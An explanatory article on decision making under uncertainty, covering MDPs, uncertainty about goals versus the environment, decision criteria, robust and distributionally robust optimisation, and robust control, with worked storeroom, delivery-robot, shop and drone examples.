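# Uncertainty About Goals and About the Environment in AI Decision Making and Control Theory

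## What can be uncertain when a machine chooses an action?

Decision making under uncertainty is the study of how a person or machine should act when an action's outcome is uncertain. Control engineers, operations researchers, economists, statisticians and AI researchers work on it, and their problems range from steering a drone through wind to choosing a patient's treatment. Both the world's response to an action and the goal of the action can be uncertain. Many mature methods deal with uncertainty about the world's response, and most of them take the goal as given. Methods for an uncertain goal are fewer and mostly newer.

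### The parts of a decision problem

Managing a storeroom is a convenient first example because the problem can be solved by hand. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) describes a stock of an item that can never exceed two units. At each step, the decision maker checks the stock and may order more. Customers then ask for zero, one or two units, with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

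The *state* of this problem is the number of units in stock. In general, a state summarizes everything about the present that is relevant to what happens next. The *actions* are the possible orders. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for every state and action. For example, with one unit in stock and no new order, one unit will remain with probability 0.1 and none with probability 0.9. The *cost function* expresses the goal. Here, each unit ordered costs 1, and a mismatch between stock and demand costs the square of the gap. Control theorists try to make the total cost small, while AI researchers usually flip the sign, call the function a *reward function* and try to make the total large. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. Over three steps, the best policy here is to order one unit when the stock has run out and nothing otherwise.

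States, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function together make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the system got there. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, write the task of solving an MDP as a search for the policy with the largest expected *return* G, where

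G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ is greater than 0 and at most 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

Powell (2019), in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*, counts more than fifteen fields that study sequential decisions and argues that the control theorists' formulation scales to real applications, while the MDP formulation suits only a narrow class of problems. With either formulation, someone still has to specify the reward or the cost.

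### Doubt about the world and doubt about the goal

*Operational uncertainty* means not knowing the state of the environment, its parameters, its disturbances or the effects of actions. In the storeroom it is uncertainty about demand. *Objective uncertainty* means not knowing what the decision maker should be trying to achieve.

Here, "objective" means "concerning the goal", not "independent of the observer". The second sense is also common in this literature. For example, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) discusses decision makers who do not know an "objective probability distribution", such as the true distribution of patients' responses to a drug. That distribution is a fact about the world, so not knowing it is operational uncertainty.

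The storeroom example shows that a program can be wrong about the goal even when it is right about the environment. Its cost rule treats one unsold unit and one unit of unmet demand as equally bad. With no stock and one step to go, ordering one unit has an expected cost of 1.3 and ordering none has an expected cost of 1.5, so the program orders one. Now suppose that demand is unchanged but the owner minds shortages only half as much as the rule assumes. The expected costs are then 1.2 for ordering one unit and 0.75 for ordering none, so the better action is to order nothing. More sales data would not expose the error, because they are evidence about customers rather than about what the owner wants.

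Operational uncertainty can come from chance or from ignorance. Badings and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car. A driver who applies the same force to the accelerator many times will reach slightly different speeds, because of small effects that nobody can realistically track. They call this *aleatoric* uncertainty, and more data will not remove it. If the engineers know only that the car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kg, their uncertainty about its weight is *epistemic*, and weighing it more accurately will reduce it. Real problems often involve both kinds, for example when an engineer knows that an outcome is random but has only a rough idea of the odds.

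### Probabilities or a bare list

A designer can describe uncertainty by assigning a probability to each possibility, or by listing the possibilities without probabilities in an *uncertainty set*. LaValle (2020), in *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, part of a textbook on robot planning, says that probabilities make sense after many observations of how the environment behaves, and that a list alone may suit a robot without such observations. Both descriptions are limited because, as Manski points out, decision theory works with a list of "known unknowns" and assumes that nothing off the list can happen.

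The case for bare lists rests on how fragile probabilities can be. Estimates from data carry statistical error, and Badings and colleagues note that optimal policies are usually highly sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities. They also see no logical justification for putting odds on the car's mass when all anyone knows is a range. (A Bayesian would put odds on it anyway, and treat them as degrees of belief.)

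When a designer lists the possible errors without giving their probabilities, it can be hard to decide which ones to leave out. *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a sonar that measures the distance to a wall. Its errors are normally small, but now and then it misses the echo and reports an infinite distance. If the designer includes infinite errors in the list, a robot that plans for the worst case will treat the sensor as useless. If the designer leaves them out, the robot's safety is not guaranteed. With probabilities, the designer can include the huge errors and treat them as very unlikely.

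### Three criteria and one delivery robot

Even a complete description of the possibilities does not determine which action to choose. Writers on decision theory mostly discuss three criteria for choosing. Let w(a, s) be the value of action a if the true state of the world is s.

- The *expected-value criterion* needs probabilities p(s). It selects the action with the largest probability-weighted average, Σ p(s) w(a, s).
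- The *worst-case criterion*, also called maximin, looks at the smallest w(a, s) for each action and selects the action for which that smallest value is largest.
- *Minimax regret* compares each action with the best one available in the same state. The shortfall, max over b of w(b, s) minus w(a, s), is the regret of action a in state s, and the criterion selects the action whose largest regret is smallest.

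*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) traces the first two to work by the statistician Abraham Wald in 1945 and 1950, though the idea of averaging is much older. Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret in a 1951 review of Wald's book.

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a house by three routes. Crossing the lawn takes 5 minutes if the grass is dry and 15 if it is wet. Following the hedge takes 6.5 minutes if the grass is dry and 10.5 if it is wet. The road takes 8 minutes in any weather. The grass is wet with probability 0.2.

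| Route | Dry | Wet | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 5 | 15 | **7.0** | 15 | 7 |
| Hedge | 6.5 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 10.5 | **2.5** |
| Road | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | **8** | 3 |

Each criterion leads to a different route. The lawn has the lowest average time, 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7.0 minutes. The road has the best worst case, 8 minutes. The hedge has the lowest maximum regret, which is the most time a robot can lose compared with the best route for that day's weather. The best route is the lawn on a dry day, at 5 minutes, and the road on a wet day, at 8 minutes. A robot can therefore lose up to 7 minutes on the lawn, 3 on the road and 2.5 along the hedge.

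All of these answers are calculated correctly, so choosing between them needs some other argument. Averages have a clear meaning when the robot makes the trip many times. Over a hundred deliveries, the lawn saves about 100 minutes compared with the road. But the averages also depend on the estimated 0.2 chance of wet grass. If that chance rises above 0.25, the hedge has the best average, and above 0.375 the road does. The worst-case and regret criteria ignore this probability, so they protect the robot from a bad estimate but also prevent it from using a good one. In LaValle's extreme example, the choice is between one euro in cash and a friend's cheque for a thousand euros, which might bounce. A worst-case reasoner takes the one euro, however rich and reliable the friend is.

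LaValle adds that for virtually any worst-case decision, one can work backwards to a set of probabilities that would have led to the same choice. By taking the road, the delivery robot acts as though the chance of wet grass were at least 0.375. It is fair to ask where that number came from, as with any other prior.

A probability may also be known only within a range. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes planners who state only a lower and an upper probability, then choose the action with the best worst-case average. If the robot's designer will say only that the chance of wet grass lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the worst-case averages are 8 minutes for the lawn, 7.7 for the hedge and 8 for the road, so the robot follows the hedge. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) lets a possibility belong to the list to some degree and multiplies its value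 by that degree. This extension behaves sensibly for expected value and minimax regret, but for the worst-case criterion it violates two of the paper's own conditions of reasonableness. The trouble could arise because, when values are positive, multiplying by a small degree can make a barely credible state look like the worst one.

A preference for the road can also arise because the cost function leaves out what the customer cares about. Suppose that the parcel contains something that spoils after ten minutes. The road is then the only route that always succeeds, and it also has the highest expected value once the designer scores deliveries by whether the contents survive. Choosing the road looked like caution about the weather because the original cost function measured delivery time instead of whether the contents survived.

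### The standard model

In all of these calculations, the designer chooses what the machine counts, whether minutes or something else. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, calls this the *standard model*: people supply a fixed, known objective, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces the idea to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and take the end for granted. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld proposed weighting outcomes by their probabilities. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility. In the twentieth, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. AI researchers adopted this notion of rationality in the 1940s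 and 1950s. Other fields use the same structure under different names. Control theorists minimise a cost function, operations researchers maximise rewards, statisticians minimise an expected loss, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups.

In the 1980s, AI researchers accepted that a machine would seldom know the exact state of the world or the effects of its actions, and probability theory became their main tool, largely because of the Bayesian networks that Judea Pearl and others developed. But Russell complains that researchers "continued to assume perfect knowledge of the objective". He thinks this assumption may be appropriate for puzzles and board games. It is not appropriate for recommending a medical treatment, because the preferences of the patient, the family, the doctors and the insurers are not known at the outset and differ from case to case.

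Textbooks support him fairly well. Mykel Kochenderfer, interviewed for Stanford HAI's *Designing Decision-Making Algorithms in an Uncertain World* (2022), says his textbook covers uncertainty about the effects of our actions, the state of the environment, the responses of others and the accuracy of our model of the world. He does not list uncertainty about the goal. In *Artificial Intelligence*, another textbook, the designer of an agent specifies the trade-offs between outcomes. Gammelli and colleagues write that dynamic programming, the classical method for solving MDPs, requires a known cost or reward function.

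In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error. It may start without knowing the reward function and discover what each step earns only by acting, but it takes every reward it receives as correct by definition. A robot that earns a point for each parcel delivered can learn which actions earn points, but the set-up gives it no way to question whether those points reflect what the customer wanted.

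The fields did have exceptions. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* connects its approach to two of them, preference elicitation (drawing out what a person wants) and the structural estimation of MDPs in economics. Some early AI work also assigned probabilities to a user's utilities. In operations research, Powell's *Modeling uncertainty* includes "goal uncertainty" as one of twelve categories, with the example of a public health programme that must weigh infections against cost. Powell's definition is narrower than the name suggests. It covers people who reach different answers because they have different goals, even though each of them may know what he or she wants.

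Russell's alternative rests on three principles, which *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* sets out:

1. The machine's purpose is to maximise the realisation of human values, and it has no purpose of its own.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those values are.
3. It can learn about them by observing the choices that people make.

Researchers have turned these principles into a formal model, the *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. Russell concedes that if the machine could never get more evidence about the goal, it might as well average over the candidate goals and act as it would under the standard model. His case therefore depends on the machine getting evidence while it is running. He counts commands, requests and permissions as evidence, as well as inaction and the artefacts and social structures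 that people have built.

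## How does optimisation research plan with unreliable data?

Optimisation researchers look for the decision that minimises a cost or maximises a profit within the constraints. Their formulas contain data such as prices, demands and the strength of materials, which planners often know only roughly or learn too late. Four families of methods deal with such data, and they differ mainly in how much the planner has to know about the possible errors.

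A shop buys an item for 4 and sells it for 10. It must order before it knows the demand, which will be 50, 100 or 150 units with equal probability. Unsold units are worthless. If the shop orders q units and demand is D, its profit is 10 × min(q, D) − 4q.

| Order | Demand 50 | Demand 100 | Demand 150 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | **300** |
| 100 | 100 | 600 | 600 | **433** | 100 |
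| 150 | −100 | 400 | 900 | 400 | −100 |

A planner might replace the uncertain demand with its average, 100, then order 100 units and expect a profit of 600. The order is right but the forecast is too high, because low demand cuts the profit by 500 and high demand adds nothing. With a unit cost of 7, the order would be wrong too. The planner would still order 100 units, which earn 133 on average, while 50 units would earn 150. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) report in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey published in *Acta Numerica* in 2025, that this mistake is known as the "flaw of averages".

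### Stochastic programming

George Dantzig, who had invented the standard algorithm for linear programming (optimisation with linear costs and constraints), proposed a remedy in *Linear Programming under Uncertainty* (1955). The planner makes some decisions now, sees the uncertain data, and then makes further decisions to correct for what happened. These corrections are the *recourse*. The problem is to

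minimise c·x + E[Q(x, ξ)]

where x is the first decision, c·x is its cost, ξ stands for the uncertain data, and Q(x, ξ) is the cost of the cheapest correction once ξ is known. E denotes the average over the probabilities of ξ. Dantzig assumed that some correction is always possible, whatever the planner did first.

Recourse can change the first decision. Suppose a second supplier will deliver extra units at 5 each once the shop knows the demand. The best first order then falls from 100 units to 50, because the shop can buy more if it needs them. With the second supplier available, a first order of 50 gives an average profit of 550, compared with 517 for a first order of 100.

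*Programming under Uncertainty* (Wets, 1966) studies the case where the only corrections are paying for a shortage or a surplus, and derives an equivalent convex problem that involves only x. In a convex problem the cost surface is shaped like a bowl, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a dip above the lowest point. More generally, a planner with a finite list of scenarios can include a separate correction for each one and solve for x and all the corrections together as one large linear program.

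The list grows quickly, however. Ten products with three demand levels each give 59,049 combinations. The planner must also know the probabilities, and errors in them do more harm than one might expect. An optimiser compares many plans and picks the one with the best estimated result, so it tends to pick a plan whose estimate is too favourable. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*, and machine learning researchers call it overfitting.

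### Chance constraints

Some requirements are hard to price. A shop may have promised its customers that it will rarely run out, without knowing what a broken promise costs. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed a method for such cases in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). In its general form the problem is to

minimise f(x) subject to Prob{F(x, ξ) ≤ 0} ≥ 1 − α

where F(x, ξ) ≤ 0 is the requirement and α is the tolerated probability of breaking it. If the shop wants to serve every customer with probability at least 0.6, an order of 100 units is enough, since demand exceeds 100 only one time in three. If it wants a probability of 0.9, it must order 150 and give up 33 of average profit.

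The planner again needs a probability distribution. In return, it is sometimes possible to remove the randomness from the problem altogether, as Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, showed. Take a constraint a·x ≤ b whose coefficients a are normally distributed with mean ā and covariance matrix V. It holds with probability 0.95 exactly when

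ā·x + 1.645 √(xᵀVx) ≤ b

The square root is the standard deviation of a·x, so the planner simply leaves a safety margin of 1.645 standard deviations.

Outside such cases the computation can be very hard. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, explain that a solver needs both a convex set of acceptable plans and a quick way to calculate the probability, a combination they call a "rare commodity". One alternative is to draw random samples of ξ and require the constraint to hold in all of them. This works for almost any distribution, but with 200 decision variables and a tolerated risk of 1%, the formula they quote requires 285,063 samples.

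Another substitute is a limit on the *conditional value at risk*, the average of F over the worst α share of cases. If that average is at or below zero, the original chance constraint must also hold. The substitute rejects some plans that the chance constraint would allow, but it accounts for the size of shortages, whereas a chance constraint treats a shortage of one unit and a shortage of a thousand as equally bad.

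### Robust optimisation

A planner without trustworthy probabilities can list the possible data in an uncertainty set Z and

minimise, over x, the maximum of ℓ(x, z) over all z in Z

where ℓ is the loss. This is the worst-case criterion from the delivery example, and for the shop it recommends ordering 50 units, which earn 300 whatever happens. Allen Soyster published the first version in 1973. It attracted little interest until the late 1990s, when Aharon Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski and others took it up. (Robust MDPs apply the same rule to uncertain transition probabilities.)

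Constraints get the same treatment, and each must hold for every z in the set. That usually means infinitely many inequalities, so it is not obvious that a computer can handle them. Suppose that a plan must satisfy 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 60, but the 3 may be off by 0.3 and the 2 by 0.4. Both errors do most damage at their upper limits, so a single inequality covers all the others:

3x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.3|x₁| + 0.4|x₂| ≤ 60

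For x₁ = x₂ = 10, the left side is 57, which is 50 from the original constraint plus a safety margin of 7. The absolute values are easy to rewrite in linear form, so the robust problem is still a linear program.

For more complicated sets, *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) gives a three-step recipe. The planner first replaces the infinite list of constraints with the worst case, which is the maximum of a linear function over the set. The planner then replaces this maximisation problem with its dual, a minimisation problem that has the same optimal value by the duality theorem. Finally, the planner drops the minimisation, because the constraint holds if any feasible solution of the dual satisfies it. This leaves a finite set of ordinary constraints.

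The value of planning for unreliable data depends on how much damage small errors do. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) measured this damage in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, using 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection that includes real planning problems. They assumed that round numbers and all coefficients in equations were exact. They treated "ugly" coefficients such as −8.598819 as measurements, changed them at random by up to 0.01%, and checked whether the standard solution still satisfied the constraints. In 13 of the 90 problems, it violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of that constraint's right-hand side.

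An error of one part in ten thousand seems to matter so much because small percentage errors in large terms can easily exceed what is left after those terms largely cancel out. In one of these constraints, the right-hand side is about 23.4, and the worst violation is 450% of that, or about 105. For changes of 0.01% to add up to 105, the absolute values of the terms on the left must total at least a million.

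*Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002), a later account of the study, reports that the robust solutions withstand errors of 0.1%, ten times larger than those in the test, and never worsen the objective by more than 1%. The researchers chose the perturbations by guessing how accurate the coefficients were, and 77 of the problems did not fail this badly. Still, users cannot tell from an ordinary solver's output which group a problem belongs to.

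### The price of robustness

The most common criticism of robust optimisation is that it is too cautious. In the shop example, the worst-case order reduces average profit by 133, almost a third, to guard against a demand level that occurs one time in three. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski themselves say that when errors are random, the set that lets every coefficient take its worst value at once is "too conservative", because independent errors rarely all go the same way.

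Replacing the box of possible coefficient values with an ellipsoid excludes the corners, where all the coefficients take their worst values at once. In the example with two coefficients, the safety margin falls from 3 + 4 = 7 to √(3² + 4²) = 5. The formula has the same form as the chance constraint for normally distributed data. If the coefficients are normal, an ellipsoid that extends Ω standard deviations leaves a probability of at most exp(−Ω²/2) that the constraint fails.

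The difference shows up in one of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's engineering examples, an antenna built from 40 rings that should send little energy in unwanted directions. With error-free settings, the standard design had a stray signal of 0.018. When they simulated errors of 0.1% in the ring settings, the figure rose to between 97 and 536, which made the design useless. Under the same errors, the fully worst-case design stayed at about 0.11 and the ellipsoidal one at about 0.065. However, they warn that the ellipsoid is justified only if there are strong reasons to think the errors are random and extreme values are very rare.

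Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a different set in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The planner chooses a *budget of uncertainty* Γ, the number of coefficients that may take their worst values at the same time:

Σ aⱼxⱼ + (the sum of the Γ largest values of dⱼ|xⱼ|) ≤ b

where dⱼ is the largest possible error in coefficient aⱼ. With Γ = 1, the margin in the small example is 4. A budget of zero gives the ordinary problem and a full budget gives complete protection, and the robust version of a linear program stays linear throughout.

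Bertsimas and Sim tested partial protection against errors on the problem of choosing the most valuable load from 200 items under a weight limit, when each weight could be off by 10%. Protecting against errors in all the weights reduced the load's value by 5.5%. Protecting against about 37 wrong weights reduced it by only 1.54%, and the probability of exceeding the limit was at most 0.57%, provided that the errors were independent and symmetric. That guarantee no longer holds if, for example, all the scales in a warehouse read low. *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (2019) adds that in some problems the solution stops changing once the budget, meaning the number of errors protected against, passes a certain level.

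Some caution also comes from fixing every decision in advance. *Adjustable* robust optimisation lets later decisions depend on the data that have arrived by then, often through a linear rule to keep the computation manageable. Gorissen and colleagues note that its guaranteed result is at least as good as the fixed plan's.

A plan with a good guarantee may still be a poor plan. Suppose again that the shop can buy extra units at 5 after seeing the demand. It orders 50 units first. If it never reorders, it earns 300 at every demand level. If it reorders whenever customers are waiting, it earns 300, 550 or 800, depending on demand. The worst case is 300 for both plans, so the criterion ranks them as equal, although the first is plainly wasteful. Dan Iancu and Nikolaos Trichakis pointed out this problem in 2014 and suggested a second round of optimisation that keeps the guarantee and improves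 the result for a more ordinary scenario. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) extends the idea to adjustable plans. In its example of choosing where to build facilities, results outside the worst case improved significantly.

These replies only partly answer the complaint. *The Value of Human Expertise* (2026) examines problems in which the planner selects a combination of items and the costs vary within a budget. Under either of two technical conditions, the costs that are worst for the robust plan are also costs under which a fully informed planner could have achieved the lowest possible total, so the robust plan's regret is as large as it can be. A planner who cares about missed opportunities as well as guarantees would have reason to use a different criterion in such problems.

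### Distributionally robust optimisation

Planning with only a range for the chance of wet grass, as in the delivery example, is a simple case of *distributionally robust optimisation*. In general, the planner specifies an *ambiguity set* 𝒫 of probability distributions and

minimises, over x, the maximum of E_P[ℓ(x, ξ)] over all P in 𝒫

Suppose the shop knows only that the probability of low demand lies between one third and one half, and that the other two levels share the rest equally. The worst distribution for any order of at least 50 units gives low demand a probability of one half. Ordering 50 units then guarantees an average of 300, ordering 100 guarantees 350 and ordering 150 guarantees 275, so the shop should order 100. It would switch to 50 only if the probability of low demand could exceed 0.6.

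Early researchers defined the set through *moments* such as the mean and variance. Herbert Scarf solved the shop's type of problem this way in 1958. The three demand levels have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 41. If the shop trusts only those two numbers, Scarf's formula gives an order of about 108 units, which guarantees an average profit of at least 400 for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation. If the three levels are equally likely, this order earns 428 on average, only 5 less than the best order.

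But very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so the set includes some that plentiful data would rule out, and it does not shrink to the true distribution however much data the planner collects. Recent work has mostly used sets that do shrink. One is the *Wasserstein ball*, which contains all distributions within a radius r of the observed frequencies. The distance between two distributions is most commonly defined as the least effort needed to turn one into the other, where effort is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. For example, moving one tenth of the probability from a demand of 100 to 50 counts as a distance of 5.

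A search through all the distributions in a ball sounds hopeless, but duality helps here too. With N observations ξ₁, …, ξ_N, the worst average loss in the ball equals the smallest value of

λr + (s₁ + … + s_N)/N

where λ ≥ 0 and, for each i, ℓ(x, z) − λ‖z − ξᵢ‖ ≤ sᵢ for every possible z. One can read λ as a price for moving probability, and sᵢ as the worst loss that can be reached from observation i after paying for the move. The search now involves N + 1 numbers instead of all distributions, and the remaining condition "for every z" is an ordinary robust constraint. For the shop, λ is 10, the selling price, because each unit of lost demand can lose one sale. A ball of radius 10 around the equal probabilities therefore lowers the guaranteed average by 100 for every order from 50 to 150. The guarantee for 100 units falls from 433 to 333, but 100 is still the best order. Extra caution changes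 the decision only when some decisions are more exposed to the errors than others.

Much current research concerns how large the radius r should be. A natural requirement is that the ball contain the true distribution with, say, 95% confidence. Kuhn and colleagues explain that with d > 2 uncertain quantities, this radius shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as much data, or 1,024 times as much for ten quantities. This requirement is often stricter than necessary, because the planner needs a reliable estimate only of the loss, not of the whole distribution. For some problems, including linear prediction, researchers have proved guarantees with a radius that shrinks like N^(−1/2), so quadrupling the data halves it. If the radius shrinks faster than this, the method eventually behaves like ordinary optimisation on the data, and if it shrinks more slowly, the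 shape of the ball matters more than the sampling error.

Planners can also choose the radius by testing candidate decisions on held-back data or by resampling their data. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) lists both among the more adaptive alternatives to the theoretical formulas, which can be conservative. *Moment Relaxations for Data-Driven Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports that some problems with recourse are still computationally difficult. Kuhn and colleagues call the statistical properties of these methods "underexplored".

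Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, compares data-driven methods by how far the true result of the chosen decision falls short of the best possible one. Lam considers robust and regularised methods whose uncertainty sets shrink as the sample grows. The paper proves that if the problem is smooth and the sample is large relative to the number of decision variables, none of these methods does better than simply optimising for the observed frequencies, because the adjustment adds both bias and variability to the shortfall. The theorem does not cover small samples or a future whose distribution differs from that of the data, which are probably the situations where a planner has most reason to worry.

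### What stays fixed

All of these methods follow the standard model and take the formula for profit or loss as given. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski count the objective function among the "structural elements" of a problem and let only its data vary. Gorissen and colleagues go further and treat the objective as certain "without loss of generality". If the cost coefficients c are uncertain, the planner introduces a new variable t, minimises t, and requires c·x ≤ t for every c in the set. This moves the uncertainty into a constraint and leaves t as the objective.

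This device can handle an uncertain selling price, but not a concern that is missing from the formula. Suppose that each customer who leaves the shop empty-handed costs the owner 3 in lost goodwill. The average profit from ordering 100 units then falls from 433 to 383, and the best order becomes 150 units, with an average profit of 400. As in the storeroom example, modelling demand more carefully would not reveal the missing cost. *Preference robust optimisation*, a more recent branch of the field, puts the decision maker's utility function into an uncertainty set, but someone still has to decide which utility functions belong there.

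## How does control theory cope with an inaccurate model?

A controller measures the results of its actions as it goes along, so it can correct mistakes that a fixed plan cannot. Suppose that x is a drone's distance in metres from its intended path, and that each control step changes it according to

next x = a·x + u

where u is the correction. If a is greater than 1, deviations grow on their own. The engineers' best guess for a is 1.1, but it could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.4.

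Suppose the drone starts one metre off its path and the true value of a is 1.4. A plan made in advance with a = 1.1 applies u = −1.1 once and then stops, because the model predicts that the drone will be back on its path. The drone is actually still 0.3 metres off, and after ten steps it is 6.2 metres off. A feedback rule u = −k·x with k = 1.1 is based on the same wrong model, but it uses a new measurement of the deviation x at each step. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 0.3, and after ten steps less than a hundredth of a millimetre remains.

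Each step multiplies the deviation by a − k, so the deviation shrinks whenever a − k is between −1 and 1. k must be between 0.4 and 1.8 for this to hold for every a from 0.8 to 1.4. Under the worst-case criterion, the best choice is k = 1.1, which keeps the size of the factor at or below 0.3. Much of control theory is about finding a good k when the system has many states and the sensors measure only some of them.

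### The LQG controller

The classic answer is the *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) controller. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, write the model as

next x = A·x + B·u + w and y = C·x + v

where x is now a list of state variables, y is what the sensors measure, A, B and C are matrices, and w and v are normally distributed noise. The controller minimises the long-run average of

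xᵀQx + uᵀRu

The matrix Q sets the penalty for deviations and R sets the penalty for control effort. For the drone, which has a single state, the cost is qx² + ru².

If the model is right, the controller with the lowest average cost for this problem has two parts. A *Kalman filter* estimates the state. It predicts the next measurement, compares the prediction with the actual reading, and adjusts its estimate in proportion to the difference. A feedback gain then multiplies the estimate as if it were the true state. Only the filter depends on the noise and only the gain depends on Q and R, so an engineer can design the two separately, a result called the *separation principle*.

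Engineers use *margins* to measure how wrong the model can be. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the actuator's strength can differ from the model without making the loop unstable. With a = k = 1.1, the drone's loop tolerates any factor between about 0.09 and 1.91. In continuous time, when the sensors show the whole state, the optimal gain always tolerates a halving of the actuator's strength and any increase. Engineers hoped for a similar guarantee for loops that include a Kalman filter.

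In 1978 John Doyle showed that there is none, using an example with two states. Let q be the weight on deviations and σ the strength of the disturbances, with the effort weight and the sensor noise both fixed at 1. The loop becomes unstable if the actuator is stronger than the model says by more than a fraction 1/(fd), where

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

If q and σ are both 60, an actuator that is more than 1% too strong makes the loop unstable. Increasing q and σ can make this tolerance arbitrarily small. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) analyzes a discrete-time version in which the loop is stable only if the actuator's strength is multiplied by a factor between 0.9802 and 1.0007.

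The split between filter and controller helps explain the problem. The filter uses the model to predict the effect of every command. If the actuator is stronger than in the model, the filter's estimate is wrong by an amount that depends on the controller's commands, and the controller bases its next command on that estimate.

Doyle's result rules out a single margin that is safe for every LQG problem, but each problem can still have its own safe margin. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that if the errors in A, B and C are below a threshold, the LQG controller designed from the wrong model still stabilises the real system, and the extra cost grows with the square of the error. The threshold depends on the system and can be tiny in problems like Doyle's.

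### Robust control

Robust control, which grew up from the late 1970s, puts the model error into the design. The engineer starts with a nominal model and adds an error of bounded size. For the drone,

a = 1.1 + 0.3δ, with δ anywhere between −1 and 1

The engineer then redraws the system as two boxes in a loop. One contains everything known, including the controller, and the other contains only δ. The known box receives a signal w and produces x, and the unknown box returns w = δ·x:

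next x = (1.1 − k)·x + 0.3w

The *gain* of a box is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal, where the size of a signal is the square root of the sum of its squared values over time. By the *small-gain theorem*, the loop is stable if both boxes are stable and the product of their gains is less than 1. A disturbance then gets smaller each time it goes round the loop. The theorem goes back to *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (Zames, 1966), in which Zames sought stability conditions without assuming that the system is linear or constant over time.

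The unknown box has a gain of at most 1. In the known box, the effects of past pushes add up to a gain of

0.3 × (1 + |1.1 − k| + |1.1 − k|² + …) = 0.3 / (1 − |1.1 − k|)

This is below 1 exactly when k lies between 0.4 and 1.8, the same range as before. The theorem also applies when a changes from step to step, a case the first calculation did not cover.

*H-infinity design* chooses the controller that minimizes the gain of the known box. For linear systems, this gain is the largest amplification at any frequency, whereas the LQG cost is an average over all frequencies. For the drone, the minimum gain is 0.3, at k = 1.1. The known box then tolerates errors in a of up to 1.0 in either direction, more than three times the error of 0.3 that the engineers allowed for. In practice, engineers weight the frequencies, because their models are usually good for slow movements and poor for fast vibrations.

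The small-gain test can be much too strict when there are several unknown quantities. Suppose a machine has two actuators with separate errors δ₁ and δ₂. The known box sends the second error signal to the first channel with a gain of 4, and the first error signal to the second channel with a gain of 0.01. The largest gain is 4, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for errors below 0.25. But a disturbance must pass through both errors to return to where it started, which multiplies it by 4 × 0.01 × δ₁ × δ₂. This product reaches 1 only when δ₁δ₂ = 25, so the loop tolerates errors of up to 5 in both actuators. The small-gain limit is twenty times lower because it allows for an error in one actuator that leaks into the other, which cannot happen here.

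The *structured singular value*, written μ, corrects this. It is 1 divided by the size of the smallest error that has the right structure and makes the loop unstable, so here μ is 0.2 instead of 4. Calculating μ exactly is hard for large problems, so engineers generally work with upper and lower bounds. A design method called *DK synthesis* alternates between improving the controller and tightening the upper bound. Box-shaped uncertainty sets in robust optimisation draw a similar complaint about strictness, and the remedy is also similar, which is to leave out combinations of errors that cannot occur.

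### What feedback cannot achieve

No design method can make a loop insensitive to everything. Let S(ω) be the *sensitivity* at frequency ω, the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without feedback. Below 1, feedback helps, and above 1 it makes matters worse. In the 1940s Hendrik Bode found a law that, in its later form for unstable systems, reads

∫₀^∞ ln S(ω) dω = π × (p₁ + p₂ + …)

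where p₁, p₂ and so on are the growth rates of the system's unstable modes. It holds for every linear controller that stabilises the system, provided that the response of the loop falls off fast enough at high frequencies. For a stable loop with no unstable parts the total is zero, so any improvement at some frequencies brings an equal deterioration at others, measured in logarithms. An unstable system starts with a debt.

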